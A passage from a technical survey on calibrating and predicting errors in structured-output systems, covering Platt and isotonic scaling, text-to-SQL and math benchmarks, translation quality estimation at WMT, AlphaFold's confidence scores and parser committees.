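For Platt scaling, the best values are $w_0 = -3.965$ and $w_1 = 1.395$. A confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.944, so its new log-odds are $-3.965 + 1.395 \times 2.944 = 0.142$, which is a probability of 0.54. The Brier score falls from 0.314 to 0.167.

Temperature scaling reaches only 0.212, with $\tau = 4.14$. Dividing positive log-odds by a positive number leaves them positive, so temperature scaling cannot move a yes-or-no confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Only 20% of the trees with confidence 0.90 are correct, and no temperature can lower their confidence to 0.20.

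Isotonic regression reproduces the observed frequencies exactly and has a Brier score of 0.164, but its lowest step is estimated from 20 trees, with a standard error of about 0.09. If the top two groups had swapped results, with 24 correct at 0.99 and 36 correct at 0.95, it would have merged them and assigned both a probability of 0.75.

### One question for every output

An ordinary classifier with ten labels can have a separate map for each label. This doesn't work for a structured predictor that outputs eight-letter words. There are $26^8$ possible spellings, about 209 billion, and almost none of them will appear in a few thousand held-out examples, so almost all of the maps would have no data to fit.

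Kuleshov and Liang avoid this by asking the same few yes-or-no questions about whatever the system outputs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the events of interest. If the system reads "land", these might be that the whole word is right and that each of its four letters is right.
2. Compute a few features of each event, such as the margin, which is how far the best word's log-probability exceeds that of the second-best.
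3. Turn the held-out set into yes-or-no examples. If the writer actually wrote "lane", the events for the first three letters count as 1, and those for the last letter and the whole word count as 0.
4. Train a forecaster to predict these marks from the features with the smallest squared error, which rewards both calibration and sharpness.

One simple forecaster finds the 100 held-out events whose features are most similar to those of the new event and returns the share that were true. Averaging over more neighbours makes the estimate less noisy but makes different outputs harder to tell apart.

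Estimating only the chance that the top label is correct helps even when there are few labels. On photographs with ten possible labels, this gave better results than fitting ten maps and normalizing their outputs.

The procedure would also suit a greedy parser trained with the perceptron. The event could be that a particular arc is correct, and the features could include the smallest lead at any step so far, which would capture the early doubt about "with anchovies".

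### Reading handwriting

Kuleshov and Liang tested their method on a handwriting reader that got 45% of words completely right. The table shows the squared loss, apparently multiplied by 100, for confidence in whole words.

| Information given to the forecaster | Loss |
|---|---|
| None (the model's raw probability) | 21.0 |
| Lowest marginal probability of any letter | 20.6 |
| Scores from classifiers that read each letter separately | 20.5 |
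| Margin between the two best words | 13.1 |
| Word length and presence in a dictionary | 4.2 |
| All features | 4.0 |

Two facts that are not scores did far better than the margin, and adding everything else gained only another 0.2. The dictionary check probably accounts for most of the improvement, since Kuleshov and Liang describe the words in this dataset as eight letters long, and a misread word usually isn't a real word. The model scores letters and neighbouring pairs of letters, so it cannot represent that "lanb" isn't a word. The check would be much less useful for surnames or part numbers, where a correct reading is often missing from the dictionary.

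For single letters, the model's own probabilities were more useful, since a dictionary is good evidence about a word but weaker evidence about any one letter in it. The raw loss was 30.2. A forecaster given only the system's chosen letter reduced it to 16.1, marginal probabilities reduced it to 12.0, and all the features together reduced it to 10.8.

More held-out examples reduced the calibration error, which quickly fell below 0.001, but left the sharpness unchanged. Better sharpness required better features.

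When a mistake does more harm on some commands than on others, a voice assistant has to weigh that harm against the chance of being wrong, and a ranking alone doesn't supply that chance. Kuleshov and Liang raised the example of Siri, which must decide whether it has understood a command or should ask again. They were replying to a reviewer of their paper who doubted that structured predictors need calibration, because users of a handwriting reader want the word, not its probability. The reviewer answered that Siri's decision requires some estimate of uncertainty, but not necessarily a calibrated one, which is right if a developer can tune a single threshold by trial and error.

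### Tags, names and answers

Jagannatha and Yu (2020) applied the same procedure to neural networks in *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing*. Depending on the task, they estimated the chance that every tag in a sentence is right, that a predicted name is right, or that a passage the system picked out answers a question. Their forecaster was a set of decision trees, which can fit a curve of almost any shape.

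Its main input was the model's probability for the output, averaged over ten runs with random parts of the network switched off. The fullest version also used how much the probability varied between runs, whether the output was the model's first, second or third choice, and, for names, the length of the name. The table gives calibration errors in percent.

| Event | Raw | Platt | Trees, probability only | Trees, more features |
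|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tags in a sentence | 35.1 | 15.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Name in news | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Name in health records | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Answer, general text | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Answer, clinical notes | 6.1 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

For whole-sentence tagging, most of the improvement over Platt scaling came from replacing its fixed curve, since the trees in the fourth column had the same single input as Platt scaling. This doesn't contradict the handwriting results, because calibration error doesn't measure sharpness, and so the table can't show how much the extra features helped separate right outputs from wrong ones.

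The forecaster also scored the model's second and third choices, so recalibration sometimes changed which choice ranked first. In a cricket report about a bowler called Such, the model gave "off-spinner Such" a probability of 0.901 as the name, and the correct "Such" 0.890. After recalibration, "Such" ranked first, with 0.866 against 0.863. Over the whole news collection, this reranking raised the F1 score only from 89.5% to 89.8%.

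### Programs and database queries

Before fitting a map for long outputs, one must choose how to combine the step probabilities into a single score. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme compared the average and the lowest token probability as confidence scores for programs that carry out a user's spoken or typed requests. T5-large had a calibration error of 18.0% with the average and 8.3% with the lowest. As with length-adjusted scores, routine tokens raise the average, so a single doubtful choice has little effect on it.

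Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme fitted no maps, but their measurements show why one map couldn't serve both of the tasks they studied. T5-small had a token-level calibration error of 1.3% on user requests and 7.6% on Spider's database questions, where it was overconfident. The database model had learned from far fewer examples, but that explains little of the gap, because the error on requests rose only to 2.4% when they cut the request data to the same number of examples, 7,794.

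Liu and colleagues did fit maps for database queries, using about 1,000 marked questions for each collection. They compared ordinary Platt scaling with a version that has several inputs:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w_0 + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_m s_m).$$

The extra inputs came from generating 20 more queries for each question and counting how many contained each clause of the chosen query. In one example, the chosen query selected a shipment number when the question called for an invoice number, and the faulty clause had a frequency of only 0.15.

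| Model and questions | Raw error | Platt | With clause counts | AUROC, raw and Platt | AUROC, clause counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, Spider | 0.163 | 0.062 | 0.026 | 0.720 | 0.779 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spider | 0.416 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.712 | 0.748 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIRD | 0.172 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BIRD | 0.234 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.665 | 0.717 |

Platt scaling greatly reduced the calibration error but, like any increasing map, left the ranking unchanged. It also gave many queries nearly the same confidence, so the scores were accurate on average but did little to show whether any one query was correct. For T5-3B, 67% of the test queries ended up between 0.8 and 0.9. For Llama 3.1 8B on BIRD, most were close to 0.3, and the Brier score was 0.213, compared with 0.230 when the model's overall accuracy was used as the confidence for every query.

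Errors in marking outputs as correct or incorrect also affect the map. Many of BIRD's gold queries are faulty, so a fitted confidence of 0.3 is the chance of passing BIRD's check, which may differ from the chance of answering the user's question.

In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) scored each output by the entropy of its most uncertain token. As a baseline, they rescaled this entropy to between 0 and 1. Averaged over four test sets, the baseline gave T5-3B a Brier score of 0.170, which Platt scaling reduced to 0.108 and isotonic regression to 0.106. A Llama 3 model with only a small set of added weights trained for the task improved much less, from 0.220 to 0.216 with Platt scaling and 0.199 with isotonic regression. Part of the gain for T5-3B reflects the weak baseline, since rescaled entropy is not designed to be a probability.

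### Mathematics problems

Ma and colleagues fitted maps to the answer-token probabilities of small open models. The table shows calibration errors for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Problems | Accuracy | Raw error | Temperature | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.169 | 0.084 | 0.020 |
| GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.091 | 0.064 |

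As few as 50 marked answers were often enough for a large improvement, and the hardest set of questions needed the fewest. Ma and colleagues explain that fitting a map to correct overconfidence requires examples of confident mistakes, which are rare when a model is accurate. At these accuracies, 50 random answers would include about 33 mistakes on GSMHard but only 9 on GSM8K.

A confidence score can have a low calibration error and still be no more useful than a constant. Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, answered 93.8% of the GSM8K problems correctly and gave its answer tokens probabilities very close to 1 almost regardless of whether they were right. Isotonic regression cut its calibration error from 0.062 to 0.019, but its Brier score afterwards was 0.059, slightly worse than the 0.058 that a constant confidence of 0.938 would have scored.

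### Invoices

Combining recalibration with new information can bring a considerable practical gain. Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen (2023), in *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, worked on a system that the Finnish company Basware uses to read invoices. Six models each predict where on the page a field, such as the total or the tax, appears. If the confidence is too low, a person checks the invoice. The old confidence score was based mainly on how many of the six models agreed, which allows only six values.

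Kivimäki and colleagues trained new models to predict whether all five important fields were correct. The models' inputs included the old statistics and the differences between the six maps of the page. They then corrected the models' scores with a three-parameter method related to Platt scaling. The share of invoices that needed no human check rose from 65.6% to 73.2% at the same error rate.

The new error-predicting models produced that increase. They raised the AUROC from 0.795 to 0.911, which rescaling the old score could not have done. The final correction made the scores usable as probabilities, so staff can set a threshold based on the error rate they will accept. The test used single-page invoices with familiar layouts, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

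### When the model, the text or the questions change

Simple maps from scores to the chance of being correct therefore do exist. Each one holds for a particular model, a particular kind of event and a particular population of inputs. Let $\pi$ be the share of outputs that are correct, and let $f_1(s)$ and $f_0(s)$ be how common score $s$ is among correct and incorrect outputs. The true chance $c(s)$ that an output with score $s$ is correct satisfies

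$$\frac{c(s)}{1 - c(s)} = \frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Suppose a score is twice as common among correct answers as among incorrect ones. Llama is 82.4% accurate on GSM8K, so an answer with that score has a 90% chance of being correct there. On GSMHard, where Llama is 35% accurate, the chance is 52%. If only the accuracy $\pi$ changed between datasets, adjusting $w_0$ in Platt scaling would be enough to correct the map. In practice, the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers, $f_1$ and $f_0$, usually change too.

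Ma and colleagues measured the calibration error of reused maps. The next table shows this error for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with maps from four sources.

| Source of the map | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Llama on GSM8K | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| Llama on GSMHard | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B on GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.824 |
| Qwen3-4B on GSMHard | 0.345 | 0.830 |

Every borrowed map was worse than using no map. The temperature fitted to Qwen's extreme probabilities was 3.90, but the best value for Llama was 1.82. With the borrowed temperature, Llama's error was 0.824, the same as its accuracy, so it must have pushed nearly all of Llama's confidences to about zero.

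Some borrowed maps did help. Llama's isotonic map from GSM8K reduced its error on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.413, because the model was overconfident on both sets, and more so on GSMHard. Qwen's isotonic map for GSMHard reduced Llama's error there to 0.095, close to the 0.064 from Llama's own map. But without marked answers from the new setting, a user can't tell whether a borrowed map helps or makes the error much worse.

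Calibration can also get worse when the text changes but the kinds of question stay the same. Jagannatha and Yu trained and calibrated a question-answering system on one collection of clinical notes, then tested it on the same kinds of question about health records from another collection. Its accuracy was 32%, and its raw calibration error was 18.7%. The forecaster with the fullest general set of features reduced that error to 12.7%, compared with 1.8% when both the system and the forecaster were trained on the second collection. They had hoped that adding a measure of how unusual the text was would improve the forecaster's estimates, but it made almost no difference.

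Refitting the forecaster on marked examples from the new records mostly repaired the calibration. But the confidences were much less sharp than those of a system trained on the new records, because the underlying model's scores still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly on those records.

Somov and Tutubalina found that even refitting may not be enough. They fitted their maps on part of each test set and checked them on the rest, so the fitting and checking questions were of the same kind. Calibration was good for questions about hospital records, which were fairly similar to the training questions. It stayed poor on the three test sets with unfamiliar databases, new query structures or longer queries. In principle, a map fitted to enough similar examples should be calibrated on average, so noise in the fitting samples may be part of the explanation.

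A map can also fail for a subgroup even when the overall population stays the same. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found that T5-large's raw calibration error was about twice as high for Spider's hardest queries as for its easiest, because its confidence didn't fall enough as its accuracy dropped. A map that uses only the raw score gives an easy query and a hard one the same confidence if their scores are equal, and that confidence will tend to be too low for the easy query and too high for the hard one. Adding the length or structure of the generated query as a feature could separate them if there are enough marked examples of each kind.

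The mix of events matters in the same way. In their reply to the reviewers, Kuleshov and Liang acknowledged that when a forecaster is fitted to several kinds of event together, users have to ask about those kinds in proportions similar to those in the fitting data. A map fitted to all of a parser's arcs would give misleading probabilities to someone who asks only about prepositions, as in the earlier example with articles.

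## Separate models trained to predict errors

Recalibration starts from a score and corrects its scale. A more ambitious approach is to train a second model, or an extra output of the first, to predict how good each answer is. Developers show it outputs that someone has already marked, and let it read the input $x$, the output $y$ and sometimes $h$, the vectors that the first model computed along the way. It then estimates

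$$q(x, y, h) \approx E[\text{quality of } y \mid x, y, h].$$

An error predictor uses more information than the score, so it can improve discrimination as well as calibration. The boundary of this category is not sharp, since the handwriting forecaster that checked a dictionary was already a small error predictor.

### From whole texts to single programs

An early model for parsers predicted a parser's accuracy on a text, not whether a single tree was correct. In *Automatic Prediction of Parser Accuracy*, Ravi, Knight and Soricut (2008) predicted a parser's F1 score for phrases on a new kind of text, without paying anyone to annotate it. Their features described the text, such as its length and unfamiliar words, the parser's trees, and how well those trees agreed with a second parser's. They reported accurate predictions for text from new domains.

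*Automatic Prediction of the Performance of Every Parser* (2024) avoids features that depend on a particular parser and reports better results using features of the text alone. This is useful for deciding whether to parse a collection of medical notes, for example. But a predictor that uses only the text can only distinguish hard sentences from easy ones. If two parsers return different trees for the same sentence, it can't help a user choose between them.

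Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018), in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, predicted the quality of individual outputs from two neural systems that turn English into code. One system wrote small automation recipes for the website IFTTT from descriptions such as "turn android phone to full volume at 7am monday to friday", and the other wrote lines of Python from a collection called DJANGO. The first had an F1 score of only 50.1%, and the second got only 53.7% of lines exactly right.

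They looked for three causes of error, each with its own features:

- The parser may be unsure of its own weights. They switched off random parts of the network, or added noise, and measured how much the output's probability changed over 30 runs. This group also included the ordinary probabilities.
- The request may be unlike the training data. They counted unknown words and measured how probable a language model found the request.
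- The request may be ambiguous. "The flight is at 9 o'clock" could mean morning or evening, so they measured how the probability was spread over the alternatives.

A set of decision trees learned to predict F1 from these features on held-out examples. The table shows the rank correlation between the resulting confidence and output quality, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship.

| Confidence based on | IFTTT | DJANGO |
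|---|---|---|
| Whole-output probability | 0.477 | 0.694 |
| All features | 0.625 | 0.793 |
| All except the parser's uncertainty | 0.595 | 0.759 |
| All except unfamiliar requests | 0.610 | 0.787 |
| All except ambiguity | 0.608 | 0.785 |

Every group of features helped, but only a little, because the features overlap. On DJANGO, the effect of random noise alone had a correlation of 0.78 with correctness, almost as high as the full model's. Features for unfamiliar requests added least, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the test requests mostly resembling the training ones. Those features might matter more in real use. The correlations don't measure calibration.

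The same method can trace uncertainty back to words in the request. Dong and colleagues passed the uncertainty of each output token backwards through the network and added up what reached each input word. A dialogue system could then ask about the most uncertain word instead of asking the user to repeat everything. Nobody knows for certain which words cause a network's uncertainty, so they used the words whose vectors were most sensitive to noise as a stand-in. About 79% of the words in the method's top four were also in the top four for noise sensitivity.

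### Estimating the quality of a translation

Machine translation has the longest-running competition for such models. Quality estimation means predicting the mark that a human judge would give a translation, using only the source text and the translation. If the source is the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" and the translation is "I don't speak Spanish!", a good estimator might return 25 out of 100. (Related systems called metrics also read a human reference translation, which a user translating something new doesn't have.)

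Bilingual annotators give the marks. In the 2025 competition at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, annotators for most languages highlighted errors and then set a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 meant "flawed" and 66 meant "good". For two language pairs, they classified each error instead, and a formula subtracted one point for each minor error and five for each major one.

Developers have usually built estimators by adjusting a pretrained language model's weights until its output matches the marks given to translations. Google's MetricX-25, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), started from Gemma 3 and learned from WMT annotations made between 2015 and 2023. In a newer approach, the developer asks a general-purpose language model to grade the translation, which requires no training on marked translations.

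Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 estimators and metrics in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. For each source text, they took pairs of translations and checked whether each estimator or metric agreed with the annotator about which translation was better or whether the two were equally good. The table shows this agreement averaged over 14 language pairs. The last column shows agreement about which of two translation systems is better overall.

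| System | What it reads | Agreement on single texts | Agreement on systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | translation and reference | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| GEMBA-v2 | source and translation | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| MetricX-25-QE | source and translation | 0.524 | 0.681 |
| Sentinel-cand | translation only | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | source and translation | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| COMETKiwi | source and translation | 0.484 | 0.526 |
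| Sentinel-src | source only | 0.193 | 0.509 |

Two Sentinel systems, each deliberately denied part of the input, show how modest the other results are. Sentinel-src is not given the translation, so it scores every pair as a tie, and its result of 0.193 means that annotators judged about 19% of pairs equal. Picking the better translation by coin toss would match the annotators on about 40% of pairs, and GEMBA-v2, the best system without a reference, matched them on 53%. Sentinel-cand is not given the source, so it can't assess whether a translation is faithful, yet it did better than COMETKiwi and GPT-4.1.

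GPT-4.1 was still the best at comparing whole systems, because many of its errors on single texts cancel out when scores are averaged. Averaging doesn't help a user who has only one translation. These texts were also paragraph-length and chosen to be difficult, so agreement may be higher on ordinary single sentences.

One entry, UvA-MT, used no separate estimator. It adjusted a translation model so that the model's token probabilities reflected quality, then used their average as the estimate. It scored 0.464, lower than every trained estimator in the table that reads the translation. A dedicated estimator is evidently still useful even when a model's probabilities have been trained to reflect quality.

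Large language models did much better in 2026. *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Tencent Hunyuan Team's report on its translation models, reprints the official results. The main measure for single texts was now the correlation between differences in estimated scores and differences in human scores. The best official entry, Gemini 3.6 Flash prompted without a reference, reached 0.736, while COMETKiwi reached 0.426. The reference-based metric chrF, which had beaten the language models on single texts a year earlier, reached 0.601. The 2025 and 2026 figures are on different scales. The references also changed. According to WMT (2026), they now came from edited machine translations or a synthetic process instead of translators working from scratch.

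Human judges disagree, which limits all of these figures. The Hunyuan team had ten annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 points when the team's language-model judge, TransRubric, scored it ten times. That consistency doesn't show that TransRubric is accurate, since a model can repeat the same mistake. But TransRubric also picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator. The correct answers came from experts who had revised those same annotators' scores, which should have favoured the humans.

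### Is this translation free of errors?

A user who sees a predicted score of 87 must still decide whether to publish the translation. For that reason, WMT added a yes-or-no task in 2026 that involves detecting translations without errors. This task is the closest quality estimation comes to testing whether an output is correct.

One entrant, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), has GPT-4.1 mini look for errors in three passes and calls the text error-free if none remain afterwards. Others decide by applying a threshold to a score. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, explain that the threshold that worked best on the 2025 annotations might not suit the 2026 ones, because annotators in 2026 followed a new procedure in which they marked several translations side by side.

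Garland and Berger compared candidate systems with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no decisions and 0 for chance. Two systems could have nearly the same AUROC but behave very differently when the threshold changed. They preferred systems whose coefficient had a slightly lower but broader peak across thresholds, because a small error in the threshold then reduces the coefficient only slightly. The same preference makes sense for a user who can't check the threshold on new examples.

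Whether very bad translations are easier to detect than perfect ones depends on what is wrong with them. Some systems in the 2025 competition wrote Serbian in Latin script when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each estimator identified translations that scored below 10 points, using the threshold that gave that estimator its best result. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached an F1 score of 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, MetricX-25 49% and GEMBA-v2 29%, although GEMBA-v2 had been the best reference-free system at ranking translations. An estimator that mainly measures meaning may barely penalize an accurate translation in the wrong alphabet.

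### AlphaFold's confidence in a protein structure

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, has a built-in error predictor. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and AlphaFold predicts each residue's position in three dimensions. Biologists have used its predictions for millions of proteins that nobody has examined in a laboratory, so they rely heavily on its confidence scores.

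The measure it tries to predict is called lDDT. Take one residue and list its distances to all others that lie within 15 ångströms in the real structure. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) Then count how many of those distances the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and average the four shares:

$$\text{lDDT}_i = \frac{100}{4} \sum_{t \in \{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \bigl(\text{share of distances correct to within } t\bigr).$$

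If a residue has four neighbours and the predicted distances to them are off by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å, the shares of distances with errors below 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The residue's lDDT is the average of these shares, which is 56 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe the training in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. While the network learned to predict structures, a small extra part of it read the internal vector for each residue and tried to guess that residue's lDDT. It divided the scale from 0 to 100 into 50 bins and gave each a probability $p_i(b)$. Training rewarded it for putting probability on the bin that contained the true value. The confidence, pLDDT, is the average of the bin centres $v_b$:

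$$\text{pLDDT}_i = \sum_{b=1}^{50} p_i(b)\,v_b.$$

A pLDDT of 82 is therefore an expected score, not an 82% chance that the residue is correct. The network could have assigned nearly all the probability to scores near 82, or it could have assigned a probability of 0.7 to a score of 91 and 0.3 to a score of 61.

Many proteins consist of two or more compact domains joined by a flexible link. AlphaFold can predict each domain perfectly but place them at the wrong angle, and most residues would still have a high lDDT because it compares only nearby residues. To account for such errors, AlphaFold also estimates how far residue $j$ would be from its true position if the predicted and real structures were aligned at residue $i$. This is called the predicted aligned error, and AlphaFold estimates it for every pair of residues, again by assigning probabilities to bins. If the expected error is 2 Å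 within each domain but 20 Å between them, a biologist can trust the domains but should ignore their arrangement.

Jumper and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than any in the training data. The best-fitting line was

$$\text{lDDT} = 0.997 \times \text{pLDDT} - 1.17,$$

so chains with an average pLDDT of 90 had an lDDT of about 88.6. This is remarkably close for a predictor that learned on the same proteins as the network it was judging. The correlation was 0.76, which leaves over 40% of the variation between chains unexplained. A whole-structure score calculated from the aligned errors did better, with a correlation of 0.85 with the measure it was meant to predict.

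### Where high confidence was wrong

Those tests compared predictions with published structures, which are interpretations of experimental data. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions for 102 proteins directly with the data. X-ray experiments on crystals produce a map of where the electrons are, and a correct structure should fit the map. Published structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions. Much of the gap came from distortion over long distances and from misplaced domains, which pLDDT isn't designed to detect.

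Some errors were local, however. Among residues with a pLDDT above 90, the highest category, about 10% were more than 2 Å from their experimental position, which is enough to mislead someone designing a drug to fit a particular pocket. Packing in a crystal can also change a protein's shape, so a mismatch is not always a prediction error. But Terwilliger and colleagues found a typical difference of 0.6 Å between crystals of the same protein packed in different ways, compared with 1.0 Å between predictions and published structures.

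Proteins with two stable shapes cause a different problem, much like sentences with two legitimate readings. Chakravarty and Porter (2022) examined 98 such proteins in *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching*. In 94% of cases, the predictions matched one known shape but not the other. AlphaFold's confidence was still moderate to high for 74% of the residues that change shape. A high pLDDT may be accurate for the predicted shape, but it doesn't show that the protein has another.

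AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules. It generates structures by gradually removing noise, but ordinary training covers only one step of that process, so it produces no finished structure whose errors can be measured. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) therefore had the network generate a full structure during training using a shortened version of the process, measured its errors, and trained the confidence outputs to predict them. Confidence again rose with accuracy, including for the contacts between molecules.

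The new method introduced new errors. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts ordered structure in regions that have no fixed shape, though it usually gives these regions very low confidence. It also has trouble with proteins that change shape. Cereblon, a protein that several cancer drugs bind to, is open when nothing is bound and closed when a drug is. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases, including in all ten samples of the unbound protein that Abramson and colleagues show.

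### Reading a language model's internal states

AlphaFold computes its confidence score from vectors inside its network, and researchers have tried using language models' internal vectors in a similar way. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small classifier on a model's vectors to tell true sentences from false ones. It was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The grammaticality probes described earlier are a simpler version of this method. But Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that classifiers trained to detect errors on one set of questions often failed on another, which suggests that a model has no single internal signal of correctness.

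Companies that sell access to a model usually hide its vectors. *Trust in One Round* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) introduced Structural Confidence, a method that uses a different model's vectors instead. GPT-4o writes an answer, and BERT, a much smaller and older model, processes the question and answer together. The method treats BERT's vectors, one per token, as a path and describes it with 70 numbers, such as how far it moves from one token to the next. Decision trees then compute a confidence score from these numbers and a vector that summarizes the text's meaning.

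Yang and colleagues tested it on claims to verify (FEVER), scientific claims (SciFact) and short biographies (WikiBio). The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Confidence based on | FEVER | SciFact | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through BERT's vectors | 0.573 | 0.460 | 0.543 |
| Meaning vector | 0.682 | 0.255 | 0.683 |
| Both (Structural Confidence) | 0.683 | 0.335 | 0.686 |
| Average token log-probability, from another model | 0.438 | 0.505 | 0.485 |
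| SelfCheckGPT, a separate contradiction checker | 0.700 | 0.458 | 0.564 |

On FEVER and WikiBio, adding the path features to the meaning vector improved the score by only 0.003 at most. On SciFact, the full method did much worse than chance, ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one only about a third of the time. The decision trees had learned from SciFact examples, so the training and test examples probably differed in some important way. The path features scored 0.460 on SciFact, which is no better than guessing, although Yang and colleagues describe them as degrading smoothly there.

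The method is based on the theory that a model's vectors move smoothly when the model is confident and erratically when it isn't. These results hardly test that theory, because GPT-4o wrote the answers and the vectors came from BERT, which had access only to the text and not to GPT-4o's uncertainty. The method's practical advantage is speed, since SelfCheckGPT needed about six times as much computation.

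### Shared blind spots and ageing

Critics of error predictors argue that a second model will fail where the first does, because it is often trained on similar data and, when it is part of the same network, its input vectors already contain the mistake. The best evidence for this comes from AlphaFold. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) used AlphaFold to generate a huge number of varied structures for proteins with two shapes. Some of these matched the second shape, but AlphaFold 2's confidence scores tended to be higher for other structures.

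An estimator's scores become less reliable when translation systems are trained to maximize them. Many developers use these scores as a reward, so their systems learn to produce translations that the estimator overrates. When Lavie and colleagues excluded systems that might have been trained this way, MetricX-25-QE's agreement with human rankings of systems rose from 0.681 to 0.747, while GPT-4.1's barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.840. Sentinel-cand's agreement also rose, from 0.572 to 0.684, although few developers would use it as a reward. It presumably shares biases with the estimators they do use.

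This objection doesn't always hold, because the second model learns from marks that the first never saw. Sampling couldn't reveal that Keith and colleagues' parser used the label "compound" in people's names where the treebank had "name". An error predictor trained on a few hundred marked trees could easily learn that "compound" between two capitalized words is usually wrong. It can correct for any systematic error, but only if the error appears often enough in its training marks.

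An error predictor learns the mistakes of a particular model, so it can become outdated when that model changes. If the developers later retrain the parser to follow the treebank's rule for names, the error predictor will keep flagging names that are now right. The problem is worse for an error predictor that reads the model's internal vectors, because retraining the model can change what every number in them means, and the predictor must then be retrained too. One that reads only text will still run after an update, but the new model's mistakes may be unlike any in the predictor's training data.

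An error predictor can become outdated within a few years. COMETKiwi, trained mainly on translations submitted to WMT between 2017 and 2019, was among the best reference-free estimators of 2022. By 2025, a system that couldn't see the source text ranked individual translations slightly better than COMETKiwi did. Age was not the only cause, because the test had also changed to include longer texts, new languages and translations by large language models. Whatever the cause, users can detect such a decline only by marking a fresh sample of the current system's outputs.

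## Agreement among several outputs

Another way to check an output needs no marked examples. A user can ask several systems for an answer, or ask one system several times, and see whether the answers match. Suppose two parsers each attach a phrase correctly 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently and, when wrong, pick one of ten wrong heads at random. Both are right 64% of the time, and they pick the same wrong head only 0.4% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

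$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2/10} \approx 0.994.$$

With only one plausible wrong head, as with "with anchovies", the chance that the agreed answer is correct drops to 94%. If the parsers always made the same mistakes, they would agree on everything, so their agreement would leave the chance at 80%. The method works only if wrong answers are less likely to match than right ones.

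### Committees of parsers

A single parser's score doesn't show whether its choice would survive a change in the training data. Reichart and Rappoport (2007), in *An Ensemble Method for Selection of High Quality Parses*, tested this directly by training 20 copies of a parser, each on a different random sample of 13,000 sentences from a newspaper treebank of about 40,000. (Perturbing a parser's weights or sampling its trees, by contrast, produces alternatives from a single trained parser.) Another copy, trained on the whole treebank, supplied the tree for the user. To grade a sentence, they picked one committee member $l$ at random and averaged the F1 scores of the other members' trees against its tree:

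$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i \neq l} F_1(t_i, t_l).$$

They reasoned that if a parser has learned a construction well, it will probably produce the same tree after a modest change in its training data. The table compares the accuracy of the trees for sentences on which the whole committee agreed with the accuracy for the same number of sentences with the highest parser probability. The Charniak and Johnson parser already reranks its 50 best trees before choosing one.

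| Parser | Test text | F1, full agreement | F1, highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | Newspaper | 97.1 | 94.8 |
| Collins | Brown corpus (mixed prose) | 95.4 | 86.3 |
| Charniak and Johnson | Newspaper | 97.2 | 95.6 |
| Charniak and Johnson | Brown corpus (mixed prose) | 96.3 | 91.8 |

Agreement helped most on the unfamiliar text, but it was compared with a weak score, the joint probability of the tree and the sentence. This probability is lower for longer sentences and those with rare words, whether or not the tree is right. For the Collins parser on the Brown corpus, choosing the most probable parses was scarcely better than choosing the shortest sentences.

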